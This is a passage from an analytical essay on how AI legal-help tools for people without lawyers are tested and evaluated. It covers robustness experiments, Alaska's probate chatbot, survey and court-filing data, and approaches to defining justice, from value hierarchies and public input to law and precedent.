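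Lou and Shin's argument combines two bodies of research, one of which is about people without lawyers. In a survey of American federal courts, chief judges and clerks described self-represented litigants' documents as hard to read, with important facts missing or buried. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people were worse than trained lawyers at reporting legally relevant details from the same facts. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions.

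In the other body of research, language models tend to perform worse when a prompt has similar defects. They can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and typos can reduce their accuracy. When essential information is missing, a model should ask for it or decline to answer, but often it does neither. Lou and Shin cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason better reduced their tendency to abstain by an average of 24%. If that carries over to law, the training that raises a model's benchmark score could make the model less useful to the tenant who left out the letter.

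They call performance on tidied questions an upper bound and performance on real people's questions a lower bound. Benchmarks measure only the upper bound, so developers could raise it for years without noticing that performance on real people's questions had stalled or fallen. Lawyers would benefit most from the improvement, and the gap between people with and without lawyers could widen.

To illustrate the argument, they ran a small experiment on LEXam, a benchmark made from law school exams. They gave 100 randomly chosen English multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, to three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They then changed the questions in three ways.

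The first change put a typo in every fourth, third or second word by deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The second put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it, and removed the line breaks so that the model couldn't use the layout to find the question. The third inserted two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer choices.

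Accuracy generally fell under all three changes, though not every model got steadily worse as typos became more frequent. Each change also altered the ranking of the three models. If that result holds up, the model that scores best on clean questions may not be the best choice for a legal aid body's clients.

Lou and Shin present the experiment as a primer and rightly draw no firm conclusions from it, given its small size. Suppose that, after typos are added, a model gets ten questions wrong that it had answered correctly and five right that it had answered incorrectly. Its accuracy falls by five percentage points. If typos made no difference and answers just varied from one run to the next, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time. Changes in the ranking of three similar models need even more caution.

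The models were also small, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the experiment can't show how today's best models respond to untidy questions. The changes are also somewhat artificial. Few people make a typo in every second word or add sixty sentences about scenery to a question about a deposit. Lou and Shin reply that scenery is an easy case, because a model can recognise it as irrelevant more easily than it could the letting agent's rudeness. They are probably right, but they didn't test this.

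The experiment leaves out missing facts and mistaken beliefs about the law, which are the defects most likely to hurt a tenant. They would be hard to include in a multiple-choice test, where the model can't ask questions. The "bounds" are also not really bounds, because a chatbot that asked the tenant whether she had ever written to her landlord might do much better than a single reply to her first message would suggest.

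The gap could widen as predicted while people without lawyers still get better help than before. Suppose that, on some scale of quality, AI raises the help lawyers' clients get from 80 to 95 and the help people get on their own from 10 to 20. The gap grows from 70 to 75. In an application for a benefit, where an official applies a fixed rule, the improvement from 10 to 20 is what counts. In a dispute with a landlord whose lawyer has better tools, the gap may matter more, because the lawyer will use those tools against the tenant.

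### Alaska narrows its goal

Alaska's courts had to decide how to handle some of these problems before releasing a chatbot to help people without lawyers through probate. Thomson Reuters describes how the courts built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) with the company LawDroid, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that works with American courts. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that the aim was to "replicate what our human facilitators at the self-help center are able to share".

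*February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) reports that the team wrote 91 questions people might ask about probate, put each one to the chatbot AVA, recorded the responses and judged how accurate and clear they were. LawDroid then revised the system. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts told NBC that whichever model they used, the chatbot went beyond the material it was supposed to rely on. When they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though Alaska doesn't have one.

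The project was supposed to take three months but took more than a year. Marz said the team was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion", because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The courts released AVA in January 2026 with a narrower goal. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, AVA gives information about Alaskan probate from the courts' own webpages, with links to the pages it used. It can't give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, or look at a form they have filled in.

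The courts used testing responsibly by narrowing the specification to fit what the system could do. But the narrower goal also leaves more of the work to users. The courts warn that AVA may make mistakes and tell people to check its answers against the linked pages, which is hard for anyone who asked AVA because they couldn't understand those pages.

After several rounds of testing, the team reduced the 91 questions to a core set of 15 for continued quality control, which is understandable because Marz described the work as very labour-intensive. But even if AVA answered all 15 correctly, and they were a random sample of what people ask, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%, compared with about 3% for 91 correct answers. Goodhart's law also applies on a small scale, because the team had been revising AVA in response to its test questions, which makes good results on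 those questions weaker evidence of how it would answer new ones.

The courts are unusually well placed to go further, because they keep transcripts of the conversations and hold the probate files. They also say that they may have an outside organisation audit the answers and publish a report. The courts could ask some users for permission to follow their cases, then check whether staff had to return their forms for correction, much as the English court service examined applications that its caseworkers had stopped. AVA's transcripts alone couldn't link users to their cases, because the courts tell people not to type in their names.

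### What people do with the answer

Few people with a legal problem will use a court's own chatbot, because most courts don't have one and most problems never reach a court. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, therefore studied how people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They surveyed 3,287 people across the UK in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it.

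The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who answer surveys online are probably more comfortable with computers than others of the same age, so the share in the whole population may be lower. Among people in the sample with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely to be male and employed. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) warns that AI could reduce barriers for some people and increase them for others.

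Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, so they also used more of the other sources. They were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, or a legal helpline, but less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). Some may have used a chatbot instead of a solicitor they could have afforded, while others may never have had that choice, and the two groups can't be distinguished from the survey data.

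Seventy-seven people also shared their conversations. They asked about deposits, faulty goods, dismissals and what happens in court. Many wanted help with drafting, and one person who had heard from a bailiff asked for a script to use on the phone. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". A third was unhappy that their solicitor had checked the height of a building on Google Maps, and wanted a second opinion on the solicitor's work. These conversations are good evidence of what people want from legal help, including some who already have a lawyer, but weaker evidence of how common each request is, because people chose which conversations to share.

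JUSTICE has not yet reported whether the chatbots' answers were right, whether people acted on them, or how the disputes ended. The researchers plan to start investigating these questions with follow-up interviews. So far, the study shows that people use chatbots to deal with legal problems, but not whether the chatbots help.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts on the discussion website Reddit by people who had used AI for a legal problem, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of these AI users described checking the advice, by asking several models or by posting it for other people to criticise.

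The researchers conclude that people usually act on AI advice because it sounds like a lawyer and reassures them. This goes further than the evidence supports. Someone posting on Reddit may well leave out the time she spent looking up the statute, and people who post about using ChatGPT in a dispute are not typical of those who use it. Asking several models isn't a strong check on the advice, since they may have learned the same mistake.

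Williams suggests a more direct measure, borrowed from research on pilots and control room operators. A researcher would record how often people accept correct advice and how often they catch incorrect advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 people correct advice and 20 people incorrect advice, and everyone trusts and follows it. A prominent warning might lead a quarter of the first group and half of the second to ignore the advice, so that 60 people act on correct advice and 10 on incorrect advice. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how much harm the incorrect advice does and what other guidance those people have.

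Some mistakes are almost impossible for a user to catch. She might discover that a case cited in her letter doesn't exist by searching for it. But if the letter is accurate except that it leaves out the time limit for her claim, nothing will look wrong, and she can find the omission only by redoing the legal research. Williams has found no research on whether people without lawyers can assess the quality of legal writing by AI. New York's courts have nevertheless adopted a model rule that requires these litigants, like lawyers, to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings. Individual judges may choose whether to apply it.

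### More lawsuits, unchanged results

Court records allow researchers to study far more people, though only those who reach a court. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California analysed 4.5 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2005 and 2026. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that for two decades people suing without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases. In fiscal year 2025 they accounted for 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, nearly double the average number before AI. Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* adds that these figures exclude prisoners. Lou and Shin cite a federal count in which 27% of civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had a self-represented party on at least one side. The exclusion of prisoners probably explains much of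 the difference.

Shah and Levy attribute much of the rise to cheap chatbots, and several facts support this. The rise is concentrated in cases that depend on standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and doesn't appear in patent or securities law. Almost all of it is among people who sue, who can choose whether to go to court, rather than people being sued. It appears in 44 of the 50 states, which makes a local cause unlikely. But other national changes could also produce a rise in most states at once, and federal policy and the backlog of immigration cases both changed over the same years.

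The researchers also ran an AI text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. These percentages fit a sample of about 200 complaints a year, so the latest figure would represent about 36 complaints, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The increase is much too large to be chance. It shows that people are using AI to write complaints, but some of them would have sued anyway.

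Vermont has the clearest link between AI and new cases. About 45 people a year used to sue there without a lawyer, and in fiscal year 2024 more than 1,100 did. Nearly all the growth came from people asking the court to make the immigration service decide stalled applications. Guides on Reddit recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in Vermont because the court there was thought to be fast. Even here AI was only part of the method, because the guides also supplied the legal strategy and the choice of court.

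According to The Decoder, the distribution of outcomes is largely unchanged. But if AI has brought more people into court, a larger number of people may still have benefited. For example, at a 10% success rate, 2,000 people win something if 20,000 sue, and 4,000 do if 40,000 sue.

The unchanged rate could also hide either an improvement or a decline for the original group. Suppose AI raises the original 20,000 people's win rate to 15%, while the 20,000 newcomers have weaker cases and win 5% of the time. The overall rate is still 10%. It would also be 10% if bad advice had cut the original group's rate to 5% and the newcomers won 15% of the time. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to compare cases of similar strength, which is hard when a chatbot has written the documents that describe them.

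The outcome in the court's file also isn't always the one that matters to the person. If the immigration service responds to a lawsuit in Vermont by deciding the application, the applicant has what she sued for and may drop the case, and the court record then shows only a dismissal. If the service just moved her application to the front of the line, someone who didn't know about the Reddit guides may now wait longer. A study of court outcomes would not record her success or the other person's delay.

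The courts have become busier. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented plaintiffs were generating 158% more docket entries per court in the first 180 days of their cases than before AI. The number of such cases roughly doubled, so entries per case rose by perhaps 30%, not far from the 23% rise in cases with lawyers. The extra entries therefore seem to come mainly from more people suing, though lawyers are producing more too. The average case doesn't yet take longer, but Shah told the *Washington Post* that if courts can't manage the rise, they "will basically have to grind to a halt".

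England and Wales may be seeing something similar. County court claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. JUSTICE, which cites these figures, calls this a correlation because the courts were also recovering from the pandemic.

### What a test of outcomes would need

An AI assistant can't make a landlord reply to a tenant. A dispute can't end by agreement unless both sides take part, which Malik calls the "submission problem", a term from the economists William Landes and Richard Posner. Even a perfectly drafted letter may achieve nothing if the landlord ignores it and the tenant can't afford to go further. An evaluator therefore has to track what happens in the dispute and compare the tenant's outcome with those of similar people who didn't use the assistant.

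Comparing people who chose to use AI legal help with those who didn't isn't enough to show whether it gets people closer to justice, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the JUSTICE survey, for example, chatbot users consulted nearly twice as many sources of help as everyone else.

A housing charity could avoid this by offering the assistant to half of the tenants who contact it, chosen at random, and giving the other half its usual leaflet. After three months it would ask everyone whether the landlord had done the repairs, and check some of the homes. If 50% of tenants normally get their repairs, the charity would need about 390 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

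If only half of the tenants offered the assistant used it, the difference between the groups would shrink to five percentage points, and the charity would need more tenants, about 1,560 in each group. It would also have to compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, because counting only those who used it would mean comparing keen users with the rest. Some tenants who got the leaflet would ask ChatGPT anyway. The trial would then test whether the charity's assistant was better than what people already use, which is useful to know but different from whether AI helps.

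The tenants may also be competing with each other for a limited number of hearing dates. If the assistant helps half of a town's tenants file better claims sooner, they may get hearings ahead of the other half. The trial would then show a benefit even though the court had heard no more cases than before. To detect this, the charity would have to randomise whole towns with separate courts, offer the assistant to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, and count the repairs in each.

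## Can principles, public judgement or the law supply the definition?

Counting repairs works as a test because the charity has already decided that its assistant exists to get repairs done. Most public bodies haven't settled their aim so clearly. The Ministry of Justice's *AI and data science ethics framework Design phase activity booklet* says that one reason to take care at the start of a ministry project is to ensure that its goal is valid. To find that goal, a team could start from published principles, ask the public, or look at what the law already requires.

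Researchers have worked out procedures for drawing a definition from principles, public judgement and the law. A good test case is an assistant for people who have been refused a disability benefit and want to appeal to a tribunal. Suppose its designers are told to give users an effective hearing, the second of Byrom's four elements.

### From a principle to a test

Principles are easy to find. Justice Connect (2025), an Australian legal charity, has published six for its use of AI. But lists of principles tend to lack a way to settle conflicts between them. SRLN, an American network that works on help for self-represented litigants, wants people who improve legal processes to give access to justice and due process the same priority as efficiency and profit-making. Equal priority doesn't settle whether to shorten a hearing when doing so would save money but confuse some appellants.

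The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a more disciplined way to use principles in his 2013 chapter "Translating Values into Design Requirements". He puts values at the top of a hierarchy, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something people should do or aim for if they hold the value, and a design requirement is what a particular product must do to satisfy the norm. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement that an inspector can check by measuring.

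Designers move down the hierarchy by adding detail about the situation. Logic alone isn't enough for this, because nobody can deduce a number of square centimetres from the idea of animal welfare. Designers move up the hierarchy by asking what each item is for. The floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare, so someone who thinks hens need perches more than floor can see exactly where to object. For van de Poel, much of the hierarchy's purpose is to make such judgements explicit.

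In "Designing for Human Rights in AI" (2020), Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven put human rights at the top of the hierarchy. They take four values from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) and want the people a system affects to help work out the norms and requirements. An advantage of this starting point is that many governments have already accepted it, but nearly all the work of turning the values into norms and requirements remains, as a chain for the benefits assistant shows.

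| Level | Statement | What somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Appellants get an effective hearing | Whether to improve hearings or help people avoid needing one |
| Broad norm | Appellants can participate fully, so far as practicable | How much effort and expense is practicable |
| Narrower norm | Before the hearing, appellants know which points are in dispute and what evidence bears on each | Whether participation depends mostly on knowledge, or on health, confidence or company |
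| Design requirement | The assistant reads the refusal letter, lists the disputed points in plain language and asks for evidence on each | Whether the letter gives the real reasons, and which languages to support |
| Test | Of 200 users, 90% can name the disputed points and a useful piece of evidence for each, and no language group scores below 85% | Why 90%, who decides what is useful, and which groups to check |

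The designers could borrow parts of this definition. The broad norm follows the procedural rules of the British tribunal that hears these appeals. NHeLP's *Principles for Fairer More Responsive Automated Decision Systems* (2023), from an American health-law group, would supply requirements such as plain-language explanations, interpreting and clear notices about how to appeal. NHeLP also wants agencies to ensure that a system measures what they claim it measures, which should stop anyone from reporting the 90% as the share of users who had an effective hearing.

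That claim would be false, because an appellant could pass the test and still have a poor hearing. She might know what is in dispute but be too anxious to speak, or the judge might cut her off. The designers excluded these problems when they treated participation as a matter of knowledge. Appellants writing the same norm might have cared more about being believed.

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a proposed architecture for governing AI, calls the translation of values into engineering constraints a "systematic mapping process". The chain above is systematic in that each step follows from a stated one, but two careful teams could start from the idea of an effective hearing and end with quite different tests.

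### Finding the principles an institution already has

Designers have less freedom if they first find out how the institution interprets justice. Rodriguez, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, tried this with child welfare in New York State. They selected 379 policies, used software to find common topics, then read and labelled the text by hand. To analyse justice, they narrowed the text to 5,746 excerpts and looked for the ideas of justice in them. They then used a language model to find the 20 excerpts closest in meaning to each idea, and checked their definitions against those excerpts.

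They report 13 principles of justice. Some are familiar, such as fairness and transparency. Others would probably not occur to a software engineer, such as the religious wishes of a child's parents and the claims that family members have on each other. Compiling them took judgement, and the list isn't fully consistent within the preprint, where one table defines only 12 principles and another gives some of them different names.

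Birth Match, a tool that several states including New York have used, flags a newborn if the parent has previously lost parental rights or has another child in foster care. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it serves two of the principles, protection from harm and accountability, but neglects family rights, relationships of care and transparency. Assessing the tool against the principles is more useful than calling it unjust, because a developer can see what is missing.

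The method's main weakness is that it identifies what officials have written down, whether or not that is just. Rodriguez and her co-authors accept that policies can embody the wrong version of a value. They also predict, plausibly, that a tool will fail if it departs too far from policy, because caseworkers put policy first. But someone using the method on the Australian benefits department during Robodebt might well have found income averaging among its accepted practices.

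The method also does not yet settle conflicts between principles, which Rodriguez and colleagues leave to future research. They studied only one state, and they say later work should include people who have been through the system and examine case law. But their eight design guidelines are meant for human services in general. One guideline is that any decision should leave the person better off than before. This is a reasonable aim when officials are deciding whether to take a child from her parents, but a benefits tribunal that followed it could never refuse an appeal.

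### Letting people vote through models

If appellants would choose different norms from the designers, the designers could ask them which norms they prefer. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* (2019) and let people build the decision rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one may not need it most.

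Participants repeatedly chose between two possible recipient organisations, described by facts such as the length of the journey, local poverty and how long ago each had last received food. Software fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then picked whichever model represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranked the organisations, and the software combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. The charity's staff would see a shortlist and make the final choice.

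When the researchers tested this on past donations, it sent food to poorer places than the staff had, without noticeably longer journeys. Participants also felt that their models represented them. But only about 15 people built models. Participants agreed to give the charity's staff nearly half of the voting weight and the recipient organisations roughly a quarter, with no separate group for the households who ate the food.

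The Borda count is a reasonable way to combine conflicting judgements because it favours options that most people can accept, but it has the well-known flaw that adding an option can change how the others rank against each other. Suppose an advice charity has one representative free and uses 11 people's models to decide whether Ana, Ben or Cara should have her. If Dev then asks for help too, the order of the first three could change.

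| Models | Ranking of three clients | Ranking after Dev arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Dev, Ben, Cara |
| 4 | Cara, Ben, Ana | Cara, Ben, Ana, Dev |
| 2 | Ben, Cara, Ana | Ben, Cara, Ana, Dev |
| Total points | Ana 10, **Ben 13**, Cara 10 | **Ana 21**, Ben 19, Cara 16, Dev 10 |

With three clients, first place is worth two points and second place one, so Ben gets the representative although only two models rank him first. When Dev joins as a fourth client, the representative goes to Ana instead, even though every model ranks Dev below Ana and the rankings of the other three relative to each other haven't changed. Ben might reasonably object that Dev's case has nothing to do with his. Other voting rules have other flaws, so a charity would be choosing which kind of unfairness to risk, and the participants in such a project would rarely make that choice themselves.

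### Choosing without knowing your own position

The people who built the food charity's models knew their own role in the arrangement. In "Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice", Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested a way to remove that knowledge. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose the principles of a fair society as if they didn't know what place they would have in it.

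The researchers ran five studies with 2,508 participants, based on a game about harvesting trees. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, either to raise the group's total harvest by helping the best-placed player or to give priority to the worst-placed one. Some knew their own position when they chose, and others didn't. Their pay depended on the outcome.

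People who didn't know their position more often chose to help the worst-off, and more often gave fairness as their reason. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew how it would affect them. This matters for writing a specification because a principle won't last long if people abandon it once they learn that it puts them at a disadvantage.

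The advice charity could use the same method to decide whom its representative should help. But while everyone in the game could tell who was worst off by counting trees, the worst-off benefit appellant could be the poorest, the most ill, or the person who would lose most if the appeal failed. The participants also chose between two principles written by the researchers, so someone who thought every appellant should get the same help, or the strongest legal case should come first, would have no way to say so.

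### Letting the public write the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues let the public propose principles too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults to use Polis, a website where people vote on short statements about a subject and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", the list of principles that one model uses to grade another's answers during training.

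They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions. But these tests weren't designed to show whether the public's principles were better.

The process was somewhat less majoritarian than Caputo suggests in objecting that it kept the principles that a majority supported and left minority views aside. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, in this case two, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. Their measure roughly multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement.

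Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64, so it ranks higher. The smaller group can therefore keep out principles it dislikes.

However, Caputo is right to object that the smaller group can't get its own principles in. If 95% of the smaller group and 30% of the larger one want an assistant to take extra care with people who speak little English, multiplying the two shares gives the statement a score of about 0.29. This is a serious limitation for a definition of access to justice, because access matters most to people who are few in number or easy to overlook. Multiplying also tends to remove contested statements, so the finished list may offer little guidance on the questions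 that most need an answer. Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles for when a model should put a minority's rights above the majority's wishes, as constitutional courts do.

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it didn't adopt the public's list as a whole. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a related project called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in many countries ranked possible answers to contested questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI accepted some changes and deferred or rejected others. An advantage of ranking answers over voting on principles is that it can show when two people who both want an assistant to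 be "fair" mean different things.

Experts also take over again in smaller projects. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports what people in Los Angeles County thought of a proposed AI tool for assessing wildfire risk. The researchers grouped participants' concerns into nine "value dimensions" and matched each with design requirements and the possible consequences of ignoring it. But the researchers wrote the requirements, which they call provisional until participants have worked on the design and tested a prototype. In the chain for the benefits assistant, this would mean appellants supplied the norms and designers supplied everything below them.

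The courts of England and Wales have no comparable exercise, but the Ipsos study for Byrom comes closest. In its survey, 56% of respondents were comfortable with using court data. Its discussion groups were more informative because participants set conditions, such as that decisions should not get worse and vulnerable people should not be harmed.

A designer could turn these conditions into limits on a system, but someone would have to decide how to measure whether a decision is worse. The sample of the general public probably included few people who had recently lost a home or a benefit. Ipsos reported the range of opinion without combining it into a rule, so a minister could quote the 56% and leave out the conditions.

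Public consultations like these rarely bind anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which results to use, and Amsterdam continued with its welfare model after its Participation Council told it to stop. A definition taken from the law has the advantage that courts can sometimes enforce it.

### Rules, standards and precedents

John Nay's "Law Informs Code", first circulated in 2022, is an early and detailed case for using law. He compares AI developers to people drafting a contract, because neither can foresee every situation. Lawyers deal with this by combining precise rules with broad standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, and leaving the courts to work out what a standard means as disputes arise. Nay wants AI systems to learn from the record of those disputes. He prefers law to ethics as a source of society's values because a democracy has an accepted procedure for settling what the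 law is, whereas moral philosophers have no such procedure for settling what is right.

Kolt and colleagues make a similar argument about legitimacy. Legislatures and courts are at least supposed to work in public, give reasons and answer to someone, unlike the companies that write their own models' guidance. Kolt and colleagues suggest using law as a source of rules for AI systems to follow, a source of methods for interpreting vague instructions, and a model for relationships such as that between a client and an adviser who must put the client first.

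The benefits appeal shows how the law can make a vague goal more definite. An appellant in Britain normally has one month to appeal after the department has reconsidered its decision, a rule that an assistant can apply largely by checking dates. The tribunal must also deal with cases "fairly and justly", but this is a standard, and an assistant given only those words would have to rely on whatever its training data associates with fairness.

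Precedent supplies some of the meaning. In *Kerr* (2004), a man in Northern Ireland claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral. The department refused because he hadn't given details of the circumstances of siblings with whom he had lost touch, which partly determined his entitlement. The House of Lords ruled in his favour. Baroness Hale described deciding a benefit claim as a co-operative process of investigation, in which the department must ask for the information it needs and can't hold a claimant responsible for information that only the department can get.

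The assistant's designers could derive a requirement from this ruling. If an appeal depends on a fact in the department's records, the assistant should tell the appellant to ask the department for it and shouldn't treat the missing fact as a weakness in her case. This requirement is as definite as anything in the value hierarchy, and it comes from judges who heard both sides of a real dispute.

Using the law still involves choices, such as which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, and whether to interpret a text by its literal meaning or its purpose, according to Kolt and colleagues. A designer who picks literal meaning for the one-month limit will build a stricter assistant than one who picks purpose. Kolt and colleagues also warn that legislatures often write laws expecting imperfect enforcement, so software that enforces them perfectly may be harsher than anyone intended.

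### Teaching a model from cases

Caputo explains how developers could teach a model from cases. In experiments with case-based reasoning, an expert starts with a few cases and names the facts that might matter. A language model writes variations, people decide each one, and their decisions guide what the model does in new situations. For the benefits assistant, the starting case might be a woman who appealed three weeks late because she was in hospital. The variations would change the length of the delay, and people would decide which appeals the tribunal should accept.

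They might all accept the original appeal, but for different reasons. One might think illness excuses lateness, and another that three weeks did the department no harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it lets people who disagree about justice settle a case anyway. But the agreement may not hold in other cases. If a healthy woman appeals three weeks late because she misread the letter, these two people will probably disagree, and the model can't tell from their earlier decision which of them to follow.

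Caputo's main criticism is that experts choose which facts to vary. If they think only of the length of the delay, the model may never learn that people also care whether the appellant could read the letter. He would let the language model explore more widely and have the public discuss the cases and give reasons. He also suggests adapting the Polis exercise so that people first choose principles and then decide sample cases that test them. The participants would then supply some of the meaning of "fair". He acknowledges that researchers still have to test whether any of this improves a model.

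Reasoning from cases also restrains people who would otherwise rely on grand principles. Caputo discusses Sunstein's example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes drew an analogy with earlier law, but Sunstein argues that he was really reasoning from the general public welfare without testing that principle against narrower ones. An AI system instructed to promote the public good could make a similar mistake. But *Buck v. Bell* is itself a precedent, which the Court has never expressly overruled, so learning from cases isn't enough to avoid injustice either.

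### Who is missing from the law reports

Precedents come from the cases of people who reached a court and usually stayed long enough to get a higher court's ruling. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 why this favours organisations that are often in court. An insurer or a benefits department can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. A person with only one claim is concerned with winning it and has little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future claimants.

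Published judgments can leave out a great deal of legal opinion, as Robodebt shows. Because the department avoided a public ruling on income averaging, an AI system trained in 2018 on published judgments would have had little evidence that the practice was unlawful, even though many of the tribunal members who decided such cases thought it was.

Kolt and colleagues don't reply to this objection directly, but they acknowledge that law, including judges' decisions, can reflect or amplify existing inequalities, and that AI systems might magnify them. Their proposal offers part of an answer because it uses legislation as well as cases, and a statute protects people who have never sued. The Australian legislation already tied benefits to what people earned in each fortnight, so a system that read it carefully might have spotted the problem.

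Caputo's invented cases could fill other gaps, because people can decide a case that nobody has taken to court. But someone first has to know that the situation exists. Legal needs surveys would be a good source of starting cases, as they record disputes that people abandoned or never recognised as legal problems. The resulting decisions would be public opinion about what the law should be, and would lack the authority that made precedent attractive.

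### When valid law is unjust

Kolt and colleagues think that a well-aligned system clearly must not follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, even if those laws are valid. They are less certain about laws that deepen inequality without being so plainly immoral, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. A system that chose which laws to obey could make the law less certain, apply it unequally and eventually weaken the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as a possible check on national law. They also describe obedience to law as necessary but not sufficient for a safe and ethical system.

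These replies work well for extreme cases but less well for the ordinary ones a benefits assistant would meet. From 2017, British law generally limited Universal Credit payments for children to the first two in a family. Critics thought this punished children for the size of their families, while supporters thought it fair to working parents who had to budget for each child. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the limit was compatible with human rights. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the limit from April 2026.

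In 2024, a legally aligned assistant would have told most mothers of three that the two-child limit stopped them claiming for the youngest, and it would have been right about the law. Checking the answer against human rights wouldn't have changed it, because the Supreme Court had already upheld the limit against a human rights challenge. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that a system aligned with the law changes when the law does. The same assistant would give a different answer once the limit had gone, but for the families that correction came years late. One can also defend the earlier answer, since voters and Parliament were entitled to argue about the limit, and few people would want a software company to settle the argument for them.

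The lower bound also leaves open how much help the assistant should give. The two-child limit had exceptions, including for some multiple births and some adopted children. One assistant might only state the limit, while another might ask whether any exception applied and mention the local council's hardship fund. Both could comply with the law, but the second would help a mother whose youngest children were twins far more.

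## Should justice be something a system maximises at all?

A developer who preferred the second assistant might give it the objective of getting as many people as possible what the law gives them. Critics usually complain that nobody can measure this properly. Some philosophers and lawyers would object even if developers could measure it, because they don't think justice is a quantity to be maximised.

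### Refusing the hardest cases

Suppose a legal aid office has 1,000 hours of advice to give in a year, and 600 people with good claims ask for it. Five hundred of them have simple cases that take 2 hours each. The other 100 have cases that take 20 hours each, perhaps because they need an interpreter or are too ill to give a clear account. The office buys a triage tool and sets it to help as many people as possible. The tool assigns all 1,000 hours to the simple cases, so the other 100 people get no help.

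The tool's allocation is correct by its own standard, because no other way of using the hours helps 500 people. Giving everyone an equal chance would help only about 200. But the tool's allocation leaves people with hard cases no chance of help in any year, because their cases take more hours.

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses across a society ignores that different people bear them. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, including the goal of reducing violations of those rights. A court that wanted to minimise wrongful convictions would have to convict one innocent man if that would somehow prevent two other wrongful convictions, but his right, treated as a constraint, would forbid this.

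It is less obvious that the triage tool violates anybody's rights. Nobody has a right to 20 hours of a charity's time, and with 3,000 hours of need and 1,000 hours of advice, someone has to go without. A public body has less freedom, because the state must sometimes provide a lawyer, and a rule that always refuses people whose cases are hard because of a disability may well be unlawful discrimination. Such a rule shuts people out whenever they apply, whereas running out of hours in November affects only those who happen to apply late.

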